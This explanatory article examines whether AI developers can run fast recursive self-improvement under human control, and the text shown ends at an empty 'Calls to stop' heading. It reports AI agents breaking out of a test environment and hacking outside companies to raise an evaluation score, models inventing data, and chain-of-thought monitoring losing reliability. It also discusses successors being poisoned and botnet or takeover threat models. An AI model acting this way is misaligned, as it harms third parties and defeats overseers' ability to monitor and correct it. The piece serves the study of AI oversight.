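# Whether AI developers are ready to run fast recursive self-improvement under control

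## The loop and what readiness would mean

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system helps build a better AI system, which then helps build a better one. Each pass through this loop, from a model to the successor it helped build, is a generation. The idea is decades old, but it became a practical matter only in the 2020s, when AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began to give their models a growing share of the programming and experiments that go into the next models. By late 2026 the heads of these companies were arguing in public about how fast RSI should go. Their readiness for fast RSI depends largely on whether their methods for directing, testing, watching and confining models would still work if generations followed each other quickly and people did less of the work.

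The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task would also outdo them at designing machines. It would build a better machine, which would build a better one still, and Good called the outcome an intelligence explosion. His argument is only about ability. *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), a blog essay that retells it, adds that each machine in this loop can pass on its faults to its successor along with its skill.

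### How a frontier model is made, and where AI takes part

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its developer begins with pretraining, in which a neural network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing and computer code, and training software adjusts the network's internal numbers to make later predictions slightly better. The pretrained model contains a great deal of knowledge but follows instructions poorly. Reinforcement learning (RL) helps to change that. The model attempts tasks and receives scores from, for example, a human rater, a second model, or a program that checks whether code works. Training then adjusts the model towards whatever earned a higher score. Staff test the result for useful abilities, dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, use it inside the company, and usually release it to the public later.

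In practice the stages overlap, and developers go back and forth between them. For the loop, the important moment is the start of internal use, because a model can then begin work on its successor, sometimes months before outsiders see it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out of an 11-week investigation by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The models behind the speed-up it describes were ones that Anthropic had not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

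The research that feeds these stages has its own cycle. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, divides this cycle into six phases. A team decides which question to pursue, designs an experiment, builds the code and data it needs, runs it, analyses the results, and communicates the findings to whoever makes the next decision. Epoch AI lists more than sixty tasks within these phases. Those in the run phase include catching problems in a training run as they emerge, keeping large computing clusters healthy, and keeping the service that answers users' requests stable.

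Each task also has a rating, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement). The step from 3 to 4 matters most for supervision. At 3, AI does large parts of the task, but a person makes the decisions and combines the parts. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request, and the person supervises, corrects course and approves. Epoch AI calls the ratings subjective and warns that future systems might improve AI in ways that look nothing like current human research, in which case a list of human tasks would miss the progress altogether.

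AI's contribution is most visible in building. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that several leading developers report that AI generates most of their new code. AI has also improved the computing infrastructure used to develop it. Google's AlphaEvolve proposes programs and keeps the ones that score highest on an automatic test. It has found faster routines for matrix multiplication (the arithmetic that dominates training), better schedules for data centres and simpler circuits for AI chips. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, calls this the clearest existing case of AI output feeding back into AI development. AI has changed least in how developers decide which problems to work on. Anthropic's essay on recursive self-improvement, which the survey takes as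 its starting point, describes current systems as far along in execution and the choice of problems as the remaining bottleneck.

### Degrees of closure

Companies define recursive self-improvement (RSI) differently. Some count any contribution by AI to improving models, while others count only a fully autonomous process, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* In the broad sense, RSI has gone on for years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in the same article that researchers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthropic defines RSI more narrowly, as an "AI system capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", according to Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026). Much of the apparent disagreement about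 whether RSI "has begun" comes from this difference. Here, RSI has the broad sense, and full RSI, or a closed loop, means that AI does every step without human direction, including choosing the research and approving the successor.

Several degrees lie between the two, and Chen and colleagues sort them by who validates an improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change, as when a programmer reads the code that a model proposes. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal such as a test suite or a proof checker picks out the improvements, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review. A technology that plans and carries out the development of its own successor would be new, although using a technology to make more and better of the same technology is ordinary.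 Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, gives the example of smiths who used iron to produce more iron.

The published system closest to a closed loop in the survey is A-Evolve-Training, which ran the whole post-training process (the training that follows pretraining) for a language model with 30 billion parameters. Over four rounds and several weeks, with no person in the loop, it proposed changes to the data and method, launched training runs, and used the evaluations to choose what to keep. The result scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the top human submission, and came 8th of roughly 4,000. That is impressive but some way from full RSI, because people had specified the objective and the range of options to search, and the system started from an existing model.

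### Who defines "better"

While closure describes who checks the work, Chen and colleagues' main distinction is about what the work is checked against. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed evaluator outside it. In open-ended self-improvement, the system changes both itself and the criteria or machinery it uses to judge improvement, so nothing outside the process stays fixed.

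A model that searches for faster code is a bounded case if a separate program times every candidate and checks that its output is correct. The search can run for thousands of rounds, and the meaning of "faster" stays clear. But if the model also rewrites the test for a good research assistant, and its successor trains against the new test and then rewrites it again, every generation may outscore the last by a standard that no person chose. Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, raises this possibility in the Harvard Gazette interview, where he says that people could give each new AI, among its jobs, the job of refining the current definition of "better". He concludes that AIs a few generations later might differ a lot from their ancestors, and also that such a process is hard to start.

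Nearly all the work that Chen and colleagues surveyed is bounded. Their sample leans towards recent papers and includes companies' internal work only where the companies have published it, so it is weak evidence about the most advanced practice. Their more useful finding is that self-improvement has worked best where the check is strongest, as with formal proofs and running code, and worst where a model grades itself. This helps explain why people still set the agenda, since no program can check whether a line of research was worth pursuing.

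A loop can be closed and still bounded, and A-Evolve-Training was close to that. Partway through, however, it detected that candidates were reaching record scores on its internal measure without doing any better on the external target, and it began to treat high internal scores as evidence against a candidate. This was a sensible repair, but it required the system to revise how it judged improvement, and presumably the system could replace a good measure in the same way.

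### Stability and control

Alignment is the degree to which a model tries to do what its developers and users intend, within the values meant to constrain it. Because it is a property of one model, judging the loop as a whole requires two more concepts, which are often discussed together but should be kept separate.

Stability is the property that faults in one generation shrink or stay bounded in later ones instead of growing. Take a fault that models already have. SciIntegrity-Bench, a test that Chen and colleagues describe, put seven leading models in situations where admitting failure was the only right answer. The models failed the test of integrity 34.2% of the time, and when the data for a task were missing, all seven made data up. Now imagine a loop in which some share of each generation's research reports contains invented results. Say that each successor takes on *k* times its predecessor's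 rate and that its own training adds a fresh amount *d*:

next rate = *k* × current rate + *d*

With *k* at 0.5 and *d* at 1 percentage point, a model that starts at 8% has successors at 5%, 3.5% and 2.75%, and the rate settles towards 2%. The fault never disappears, but the process is stable. With *k* at 1.5 and the same *d*, a model that starts at only 2% has successors at 4%, 7% and 11.5%. (The numbers are purely illustrative. Nobody has measured *k* for a frontier developer's loop, and real faults need not follow so simple a rule.)

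Control is people's practical ability to see what the process is doing, correct it and stop it in time. A process can be stable without being under control. If the falling sequence ran on computers where nobody read the logs and the off switch did not work, the faults would shrink without anyone knowing, and nobody could respond if a new training method pushed *k* above 1. An unstable process can also be under control, as the rising sequence would be if a team audited a sample of reports from every generation, noticed the jump to 4%, and withdrew the model before it helped to build another.

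Shorter generations can leave too little time for audits, even if *k* stays the same. If an audit takes two weeks and a generation lasts three months, the team has plenty of time. If a generation lasts one week, two more successors exist by the time the first audit is finished. Tom Davidson of the nonprofit Forethought Research makes a similar argument in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. He argues that going slowly matters most when the most extreme risks emerge, and that automated research would rush developers through that period.

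### Five questions about readiness

Whether a developer is ready therefore depends on how fast the loop runs and how fully it is closed. In *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, Kumari (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, holds that development should move as quickly as confidence in safety allows. This is hard to object to, but it leaves open what that confidence should be based on. Five questions make the principle checkable.

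1. Does alignment carry over to the successor? A well-behaved model can help to build a badly behaved one, because the successor goes through training of its own. Relevant evidence would follow the same faults through several generations; good behaviour in a single model says little about *k*.

2. Can tests and monitors reveal a failure? One way to find out is to plant known faults and count how many the checks catch. The count means less if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

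3. Can safety research keep pace? AI can speed up this research too, but somebody has to check the output. In a study called ResearchArena, the best AI agent's papers matched the average score of human submissions to a leading machine-learning conference when automated reviewers saw only the manuscripts. Reviews that also examined the underlying work showed that picture to be too rosy, as Chen and colleagues report.

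4. Can people contain the process and stop it? Containment means technical limits on what a model can reach while it is in training, in testing or in use. AI systems that do research inside a company already have insider-level access to its most sensitive code, data and models, and Sarma and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence later systems. Past incidents and drills can show how long detection takes and how long a full stop takes.

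5. Will the developer stop it? A working brake is of little use to a company that feels it cannot afford to press it. Anthropic has said that it would slow or temporarily pause its development if its global competitors verifiably did the same, according to the Los Angeles Times, which makes the answer depend partly on other companies.

The answers interact. For instance, strong containment can give developers more time when alignment is in doubt, and when the loop runs slowly, people can make up for a mediocre monitor by reading more of the work themselves. An overall verdict therefore has to be about a specific step. A safety case works this way too, as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the step is acceptably safe in its setting.

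### Where things stand, and the four views

In late 2026 AI does much of the work of AI research at the leading developers, while people set the agenda. No full RSI is publicly known to exist, and Sarma and colleagues found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its successors. The public evidence is incomplete, however, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's investigators had found most informative, METR reports. The investigators also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that is reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

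There are four views on what to do next. The first is that no developer is ready to run the loop at full speed. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI itself admits it has no known safe route to full RSI with aligned models. The second is that nobody should start a self-sustaining loop at all. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, calls the attempt probably the worst idea in human history. The third view is held by sceptics, whose case Chen and colleagues set out. They think the loop is too weak to run away because it is limited by computing power, the need for outside data and AI's poor judgement about which problems matter. The fourth is that each generation of AI can help secure the next by monitoring other AI systems, strengthening security and doing alignment research. Hyperdimensional adds that every frontier developer's safety strategy already relies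 on such help. These views can overlap. OpenAI, for example, admits that it isn't ready but also hopes that an automated AI researcher can be an automated alignment researcher.

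## The view that no developer is ready for full speed

The fullest case for going slower comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, whose company is trying to build recursive self-improvement (RSI). In his 6 September essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that OpenAI's internal results lead him to expect the present speed of progress to continue into RSI, and that he is concerned nobody is prepared for the consequences. He concludes that confidence in safety has to limit scaling, the training of ever more capable models with ever more computing power.

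### From "grown" models to a limit on speed

Pachocki argues that developers grow AI models more than they design them. They repeat a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times, which produces a system whose inner workings nobody wrote down. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside it, as neuroscientists do in a brain, but cannot fully describe how the whole system behaves. A large training run is therefore an experiment, and the results sometimes surprise OpenAI.

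An engineer can calculate how much load a bridge can bear before anyone crosses it. The equivalent for AI would be a theory of generalisation, which would explain how training in one set of situations determines what a model does in others. Pachocki says that no satisfactory theory exists and that researchers are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Until then, a developer cannot work out from a model's training how it will act in new situations.

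He adds that progress in alignment may not sufficiently outstrip progress in intelligence. Part of the reason may be that current methods tend to improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to quantify, and alignment is surely hard to quantify. He does consider GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI began to release in September 2026, significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But this is a company's judgement of its own product, and one improvement between two models does not establish a trend.

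Without a theory, developers have to gain confidence by checking their models. OpenAI is betting mainly on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts to detect misbehaviour. The idea is to reward the model for its results but leave the written reasoning unscored, so that training gives it no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. OpenAI's evaluations indicate that this method is becoming less reliable, and Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress in general.

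Pachocki concludes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to go on scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. This allows some more time at full speed, and he gives no figure for how much confidence would be enough. His conclusion depends heavily on the point about monitoring, because a developer with an excellent monitor could see and correct failures, and so could do without a theory for quite a while. He hopes that researchers can repair chain-of-thought monitoring. If they did, the case for slowing down would be much weaker.

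### Goal alignment and value alignment

Pachocki distinguishes two kinds of alignment. Goal alignment is whether a model tries to accomplish the goal people set for it, which includes knowing whose instructions take priority and working out what people mean. Value alignment is whether a model holds high-level principles and applies them sensibly when instructions are unclear, objectives conflict, or the situation is unfamiliar or hostile.

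Suppose a manager asks an AI agent to raise a new model's score on a reasoning test. The agent discovers that some test questions leaked into the training data, so the high score means little. Goal alignment is enough for the agent to report the leak, provided it understands that the manager wants a better model. Now suppose the manager tells the agent to keep the score and leave the leak out of its report to the safety team. Unless a higher-priority instruction forbids this, goal alignment gives the agent no reason to refuse. A value-aligned agent would refuse because the omission is dishonest and the safety team might approve the new model on false evidence.

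The boundary is blurry, as Pachocki admits, because serving a goal well requires some grasp of the values behind it. When he calls alignment important in the long term, he generally means value alignment. He wants future models to hold human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them. This matters more as models do more of the work of improving AI, because people then give fewer specific instructions and the models have to decide more for themselves.

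### Two ways to train for alignment

Developers currently use two main families of methods, and Pachocki finds a different weakness in each.

One family of methods builds alignment into reinforcement learning. While the model works on tasks, an evaluator, usually another AI, scores its actions against a written description of good behaviour, which companies call a spec or a constitution. This can work very well in the average case, but the evaluator can score the model only in situations that come up in training. In other situations, the model has to generalize correctly from what it learned.

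In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Pachocki points out that the agents kept to the boundary of not manipulating people to get what they wanted. But they took other actions that were out of scope and against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them in other settings. They seem to have learned the rule against manipulation better than the principle behind it.

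The other family relies on what a model absorbs in pretraining, which includes text about every sort of character. Developers can add texts that encourage good conduct, or steer the model towards the decent part of what it has already learned, in the hope that it will generalise as a decent character would. But if developers then train the model hard on very difficult objectives, it can learn to distort its decent-sounding reasoning until that reasoning permits whatever achieves the objective. For example, an agent might persuade itself that a stranger's server must be part of the exercise. Pachocki believes that recent cybersecurity incidents with another company's model probably included an example of such motivated reasoning.

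OpenAI invests in both families and in combinations of them. But a fast loop would strain both, because each successor would do research its predecessors had never done, and developers would presumably train it towards harder objectives. Pachocki thinks much more progress is necessary as models become more capable.

### OpenAI's admission about full RSI

OpenAI's official position goes almost as far. *Research acceleration* (2026), published on the same day as Pachocki's essay, says that the company does not yet know how to get safely "all the way to aligned, full RSI" and cannot assume that alignment and safety will keep pace. The post gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. It also reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

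OpenAI's admission that it has no safe route to full RSI is about the closed loop. The company wants its automated researcher to work under human supervision, and it says people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy. It can therefore still maintain that its next supervised step is safe, but it needs some way to tell when a series of such steps has gone too far. OpenAI says it will slow or stop if it finds an unacceptable risk, which also depends on its ability to detect the risk.

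### What a slowdown would buy

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues for slowing down now in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly, he writes, because AI increasingly helps to build its next generation. The second is the Hugging Face incident. It did minimal economic damage, but he argues that more capable agents with a similar level of misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that in 6–12 months a group of such agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

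That personal forecast could easily be wrong by years. Still, it adds a reason, missing from Pachocki's argument, to think that a mistake may soon do much more harm than the mistakes of 2026 did.

Amodei also addresses the old question of what anyone would do with the extra time gained by slowing down. He thinks there was no good answer in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares work on their alignment risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models fail in ways that researchers can learn from. He believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he would spend the time on operational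 excellence, alignment, testing and evaluation, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

The value of a slowdown depends on how much researchers can learn from the models they already have. Amodei calls these models an almost endless gold mine. Pachocki doubts that researchers will find a good theory of generalisation without more powerful AI. If he is right, a slowdown would lead to better tests and monitors but probably not to the theory.

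In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposes legal speed limits to prevent full RSI but rejects a pause in training as infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

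Many employees want at least the means to slow down. On 28 July 2026, staff of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. Akrolsmir's (2026) unofficial copy of the launch-day list, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) reports that the number passed 1,300 within days and included Pachocki and Amodei, and says the signatories are concerned about intense competitive pressure combined with accelerating, automated progress.

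The open letter asks for less than the headlines suggested. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, stresses that the signatories want mechanisms for future coordination and are not calling for a change of pace now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, likewise describes tools for slowing down if it ever becomes necessary. The letter is good evidence that many insiders think they may need a way to slow development, but it does not show that they all want to slow it now.

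### How fast the loop could run

All of this matters less if the loop cannot run very fast. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) examines whether it can. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They use Good's term, "intelligence explosion", for an acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. They focus on software because a company can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, while new chips and data centres take years.

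The central calculation starts from full automation of AI research. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the effective amount of research labour. Software quality then grows as

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. Once AI does all the research, better software means a larger workforce, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* becomes proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Whether progress accelerates then depends on the ratio *r* = λ/β. Each doubling of software quality comes sooner than the last if *r* is above 1, and progress fades if *r* is below 1.

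The paper takes its values from an earlier study by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates of *r* for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which makes each doubling take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as it is now, so a year's worth of today's advances would take about five weeks.

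This result is much less certain than it looks. The 90% ranges for *r* in the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so in the first two the data are compatible with progress that fades. The estimates could be too high, because the historical figures come from years when computing power grew rapidly, and some of the gains that researchers credit to better software may be due to that growth. But they could also be too low, because most of them leave out improvements made after pretraining.

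The calculation also ignores every obstacle except diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues name several others:

- Experiments need computing power. If they need proportionally more of it as the largest training runs grow, the limited evidence suggests that software alone cannot cause an explosion. The authors consider it unclear whether they do.
- Data may run short, especially in fields such as biology, where feedback from the real world is slow and expensive.
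- Some research tasks may resist automation, and nobody has good data on which ones.
- Training runs can take three months or more, although developers can improve an existing model in the meantime.

The authors also say that automation has not yet raised productivity enough for an intelligence explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

They expect speed to weaken oversight. As people do less of the research, they lose the opportunities and the expertise to find faults, and misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors. Defences may also fall behind. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them out one by one. They acknowledge that AI could also accelerate safety research, and that it might become superhuman in narrow fields well before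 it does so generally, which would give society more time. They ask governments to find out what is happening inside the companies, develop ways to pace automated research, and prepare for the consequences. Like the employees, they do not ask for a slowdown today.

### Why they keep building

One objection is that the people giving these warnings are building the thing they warn about. Pachocki says OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research with more focus, but chooses to prioritize RSI and automated alignment research. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls the reasoning circular because its answer to the dangers of powerful AI is more powerful AI.

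Pachocki replies, in part, that he now sees RSI as the only way to be at the frontier and influence the impact of advanced AI. OpenAI committed itself to large-scale computing from around 2017 for the same reason. He adds that this doesn't make a great acceleration the right choice for the research community as a whole. The position is consistent, just as a country can keep its army while it negotiates disarmament. But every rival can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody slows down.

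Amodei's sequel weakens this reply. He argues that a careful company can influence others to adopt better safety practices, and that it has more influence when it leads. But he concedes that leading also accelerates the field, and that a company that is behind still has some influence. The same blogger, thezvi, objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that rivals copy the racing too, which is a bad deal if even the best safety practices are inadequate. If a company can keep some influence without being first, it has some room to slow down on its own.

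In the rest of his reply, Pachocki says defence is the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. AI is becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he expects some agents to pursue objectives of their own. Defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and protect against rogue agents in real time. He thinks there is only a short time to use the best available models to better secure critical systems, but he warns against using the need for defence as an excuse for recklessness.

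This is a good argument for using existing models for defence right away, but a weaker one for building their successors as fast as possible. Defenders need models they can trust, and Pachocki's own premises imply that such trust is scarce. The attackers in July were OpenAI's own agents, after all. Kahn's charge of circularity is therefore somewhat persuasive against a race to build defences, but much less so against keeping roughly level with whatever hostile AI exists.

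### Whose interests the warnings serve

Critics also suspect that the warnings serve developers' commercial interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to go public while it boasts of a $30 trillion potential market. Amodei's essay offers some support for this suspicion. He writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and slowing everyone together would tend to protect whoever is ahead. Chinese critics apply the same reasoning to countries. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes a Global Times article that describes the proposal as an attempt to preserve American hegemony in technology.

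A fair amount of evidence also supports the other side. Some of the statements are awkward for the companies that make them. A company can advertise its product by claiming that it is dangerously powerful, but an admission that the company is losing the ability to monitor it is harder to use as advertising. OpenAI also paused some training after the July incident, although when it restricted work on Astra in August, about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. The 267 anonymous signatories gained no public credit. Only four of the September paper's 22 authors list an affiliation with OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft.

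The underlying belief also predates the current share sale, so the worry about speed did not begin as a sales pitch in 2026. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. They describe the expectation of a feedback loop in AI research as common among such researchers. The interviews provide little evidence, however, about whether any developer is ready.

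A company's motives matter more when it proposes a remedy than when it describes the problem. Outsiders can test whether a monitor catches planted faults, whatever its maker hopes to gain, but they should be more suspicious when companies propose to set the pace themselves. Karpf's main concern is this second case. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but asks why the industry should police itself.

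Developers can also easily endorse pacing without giving up much. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, backed Amodei's essay but added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. A model can start work on its successor before it is released, so withholding capabilities from the public would let recursive self-improvement continue at full speed.

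## The view that the loop should not be started

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Vincent Conitzer (2026), a computer scientist and game theorist, doubts that anyone knows enough to assume, as calls for a slower loop do, that some speed would be safe. He argues that researchers lack even a clear framework for thinking about what RSI would lead to. He thinks nobody can claim that it is safe as long as researchers don't understand the risks.

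Part of this view has support inside the industry. Amodei rejects a pause in AI development but calls full RSI "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The harder dispute is about the partly automated loop that companies already run, which could become fully automated before anyone has worked out what would make that safe.

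### The working group's list

In October 2026 Conitzer attended an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, and joined a working group meant to list the conditions under which starting RSI would make sense. The group's leader wanted specific, achievable conditions. One person declined to take part because he could not imagine any reasonable list. The others were also sceptical, but they filled a spreadsheet over two sessions.

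The entries had little in common. Some people wanted computer systems to be harder to break into, which a security team could start working on tomorrow. Others wanted a deep understanding of how to align more advanced AI with what is good for humanity. Another condition, which Conitzer doesn't think was a joke, was that the AI must not take over most of the universe by sending out space probes. Nobody knows what it would take to meet that condition.

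This is one participant's account of one group, at an event where most people disliked the idea of RSI, so a long list is not very surprising. Disagreement about the conditions also doesn't prove that no set of conditions would be enough. Conitzer says the participants had to ask each other what they meant by RSI, for instance whether a process still counts if people only supply hardware and approve proposals. He thinks the more basic reason for the disagreement was that they were imagining different outcomes.

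### Three levels of outcome

The loop may simply fizzle out, as Conitzer grants. If it really takes off, he sees three levels of what could follow:

- **A stronger version of today's AI.** It hacks systems and proves theorems far more easily, but it touches the physical world only through the kinds of connections that exist now. The natural precaution is better cybersecurity, including for the automated laboratories that people are now building.
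- **AI that acts in the physical world on its own.** It runs robot factories and perhaps builds new ones, but it still reasons in terms that people can follow. Secure networks would not be enough, because the AI would have machines of its own. People would also need limits on what it can build, though they could at least read its plans and object.
- **AI whose concepts people cannot follow.** People see the world changing and don't understand what is happening. Conitzer compares asking for their views to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can express a preference about dinner, but that doesn't help with the decision. Human approval would be nearly worthless as a safeguard, so whatever makes the AI behave well would have to be in place beforehand.

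A precaution that works at one level of AI capability can fail at the next. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, depends on the monitor being able to understand the reasoning it reads.

Some people consider the last level impossible because they believe humans can eventually understand anything, even if slowly. Conitzer isn't sure. He imagines an alien with poor intuitions about ordinary mechanics that could predict the result of every experiment but never conceive of the wheel. Anthropic's essay on RSI presents a much milder view, in which slow processes such as drug trials and elections still set the pace of most people's lives. Conitzer knows of hardly anyone who has worked out which level to expect.

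His demand for clarity in advance is reasonable mainly if later correction is unlikely to work. People have started many technologies without knowing where they would lead, and corrected the problems along the way. There are two arguments that this is unlikely to work for recursive self-improvement.

### The last piece of alignment work

If people cannot keep up with a fast loop, AI could also do the alignment research. Conitzer welcomes some help of this kind but thinks that fully automating the research is a contradiction in terms. Suppose a developer builds an AI alignment researcher to keep every successor aligned, then starts the loop with no further human involvement. Everything afterwards depends on whether people aligned that initial system successfully. If it has a subtly wrong idea of what people want, it may approve successors with the same idea, and nobody else is checking. Building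 the automated researcher is then the last alignment work that people do, and they would have to do it well without knowing which of the three levels they were preparing for.

Conitzer allows one possible exception. An automated researcher that could faithfully simulate people could consult the simulations, which is arguably a way of getting more human input. This isn't feasible today. A less faithful simulation would rely on a learned model of people, and that kind of model is what developers were trying to get right in the first place.

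People could stay involved, however, by reading the research in every generation, testing the successor and deciding whether to continue. The first automated researcher would then be one step in a series, and people could repair its mistakes. This reply is logically sound, because Conitzer's argument covers only full automation. It also fits Anthropic's expectations. According to a Romanian news report, *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale* (2026), the company told investors in November that it does not expect to be able to use its model Claude safely for fully autonomous development of future models without substantial human oversight.

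Conitzer responds that human involvement has to be meaningful. He gives the example of a judge who must decide whether to release someone on bail and sees that an opaque AI system has labelled the person "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple system in a familiar setting, people will find it much harder to contradict a superhuman AI that vouches for an even more capable one. They may approve each step because the AI argues that the step is safe.

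Anthropic says in its filing that it failed to identify significant accelerations in its own development before they happened and may fail again, which gives some reason to worry. Freedom Bunker reports that the company has since begun to give its staff more time by barring any newly trained model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

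Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, compared with 26 under a 14-day wait. Four is few enough for people to study each model properly, provided they can understand it. But Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts safety work, so a new model can begin alignment research immediately. On Conitzer's argument, this exemption is oddly placed, because a subtle fault in alignment research could affect every later generation.

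### The argument from a single attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the other argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It has three premises:

1. At some point AI becomes able to overpower humanity. A failure before that point leaves people able to try again, and a failure after it does not.
2. Developers can test their alignment methods only before that point, but the methods have to work after it, on systems with options that earlier systems lacked.
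3. New methods rarely work the first time in conditions that nobody could test, especially when the target is narrow.

They conclude that the attempt that matters would very probably fail and leave nobody to try again. One of their comparisons is to space probes, which engineers can test on Earth but usually cannot repair after launch.

Critics of the first premise doubt that there is a single point of no return. Power may grow gradually and be spread across many AI systems, some of which could help contain a rogue one. Failures would then worsen gradually, and the early ones would serve as warnings. The July attack on Hugging Face, for example, was serious, but people could still respond to it.

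The main objection to the second premise is that if each generation differs only slightly from the last, tests of one should provide a good deal of evidence about the next. A defender of the premise can reply that behaviour may change suddenly even while abilities grow smoothly, because a system that would seize power if it could has no reason to try until it expects to succeed.

Optimists dispute the third, saying that the target is broader than Yudkowsky and Soares believe. According to thezvi in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the blogger Scott Alexander thinks models inherit some virtue by learning to imitate people, and hopes that a series of stopgaps can hold until AI takes over the alignment research. thezvi calls the claim about inherited virtue highly misleading at best, but accepts that the stopgaps might work.

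The argument depends on the loop's speed, so it is much stronger against a fast, closed loop than against the next supervised model. If generations are months apart, people have a decent chance of noticing trouble while they can still respond, and the first two premises look doubtful. But if several generations can pass between a warning and the response, the decisive attempt might be over before anyone knows it has begun.

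### Calls to stop

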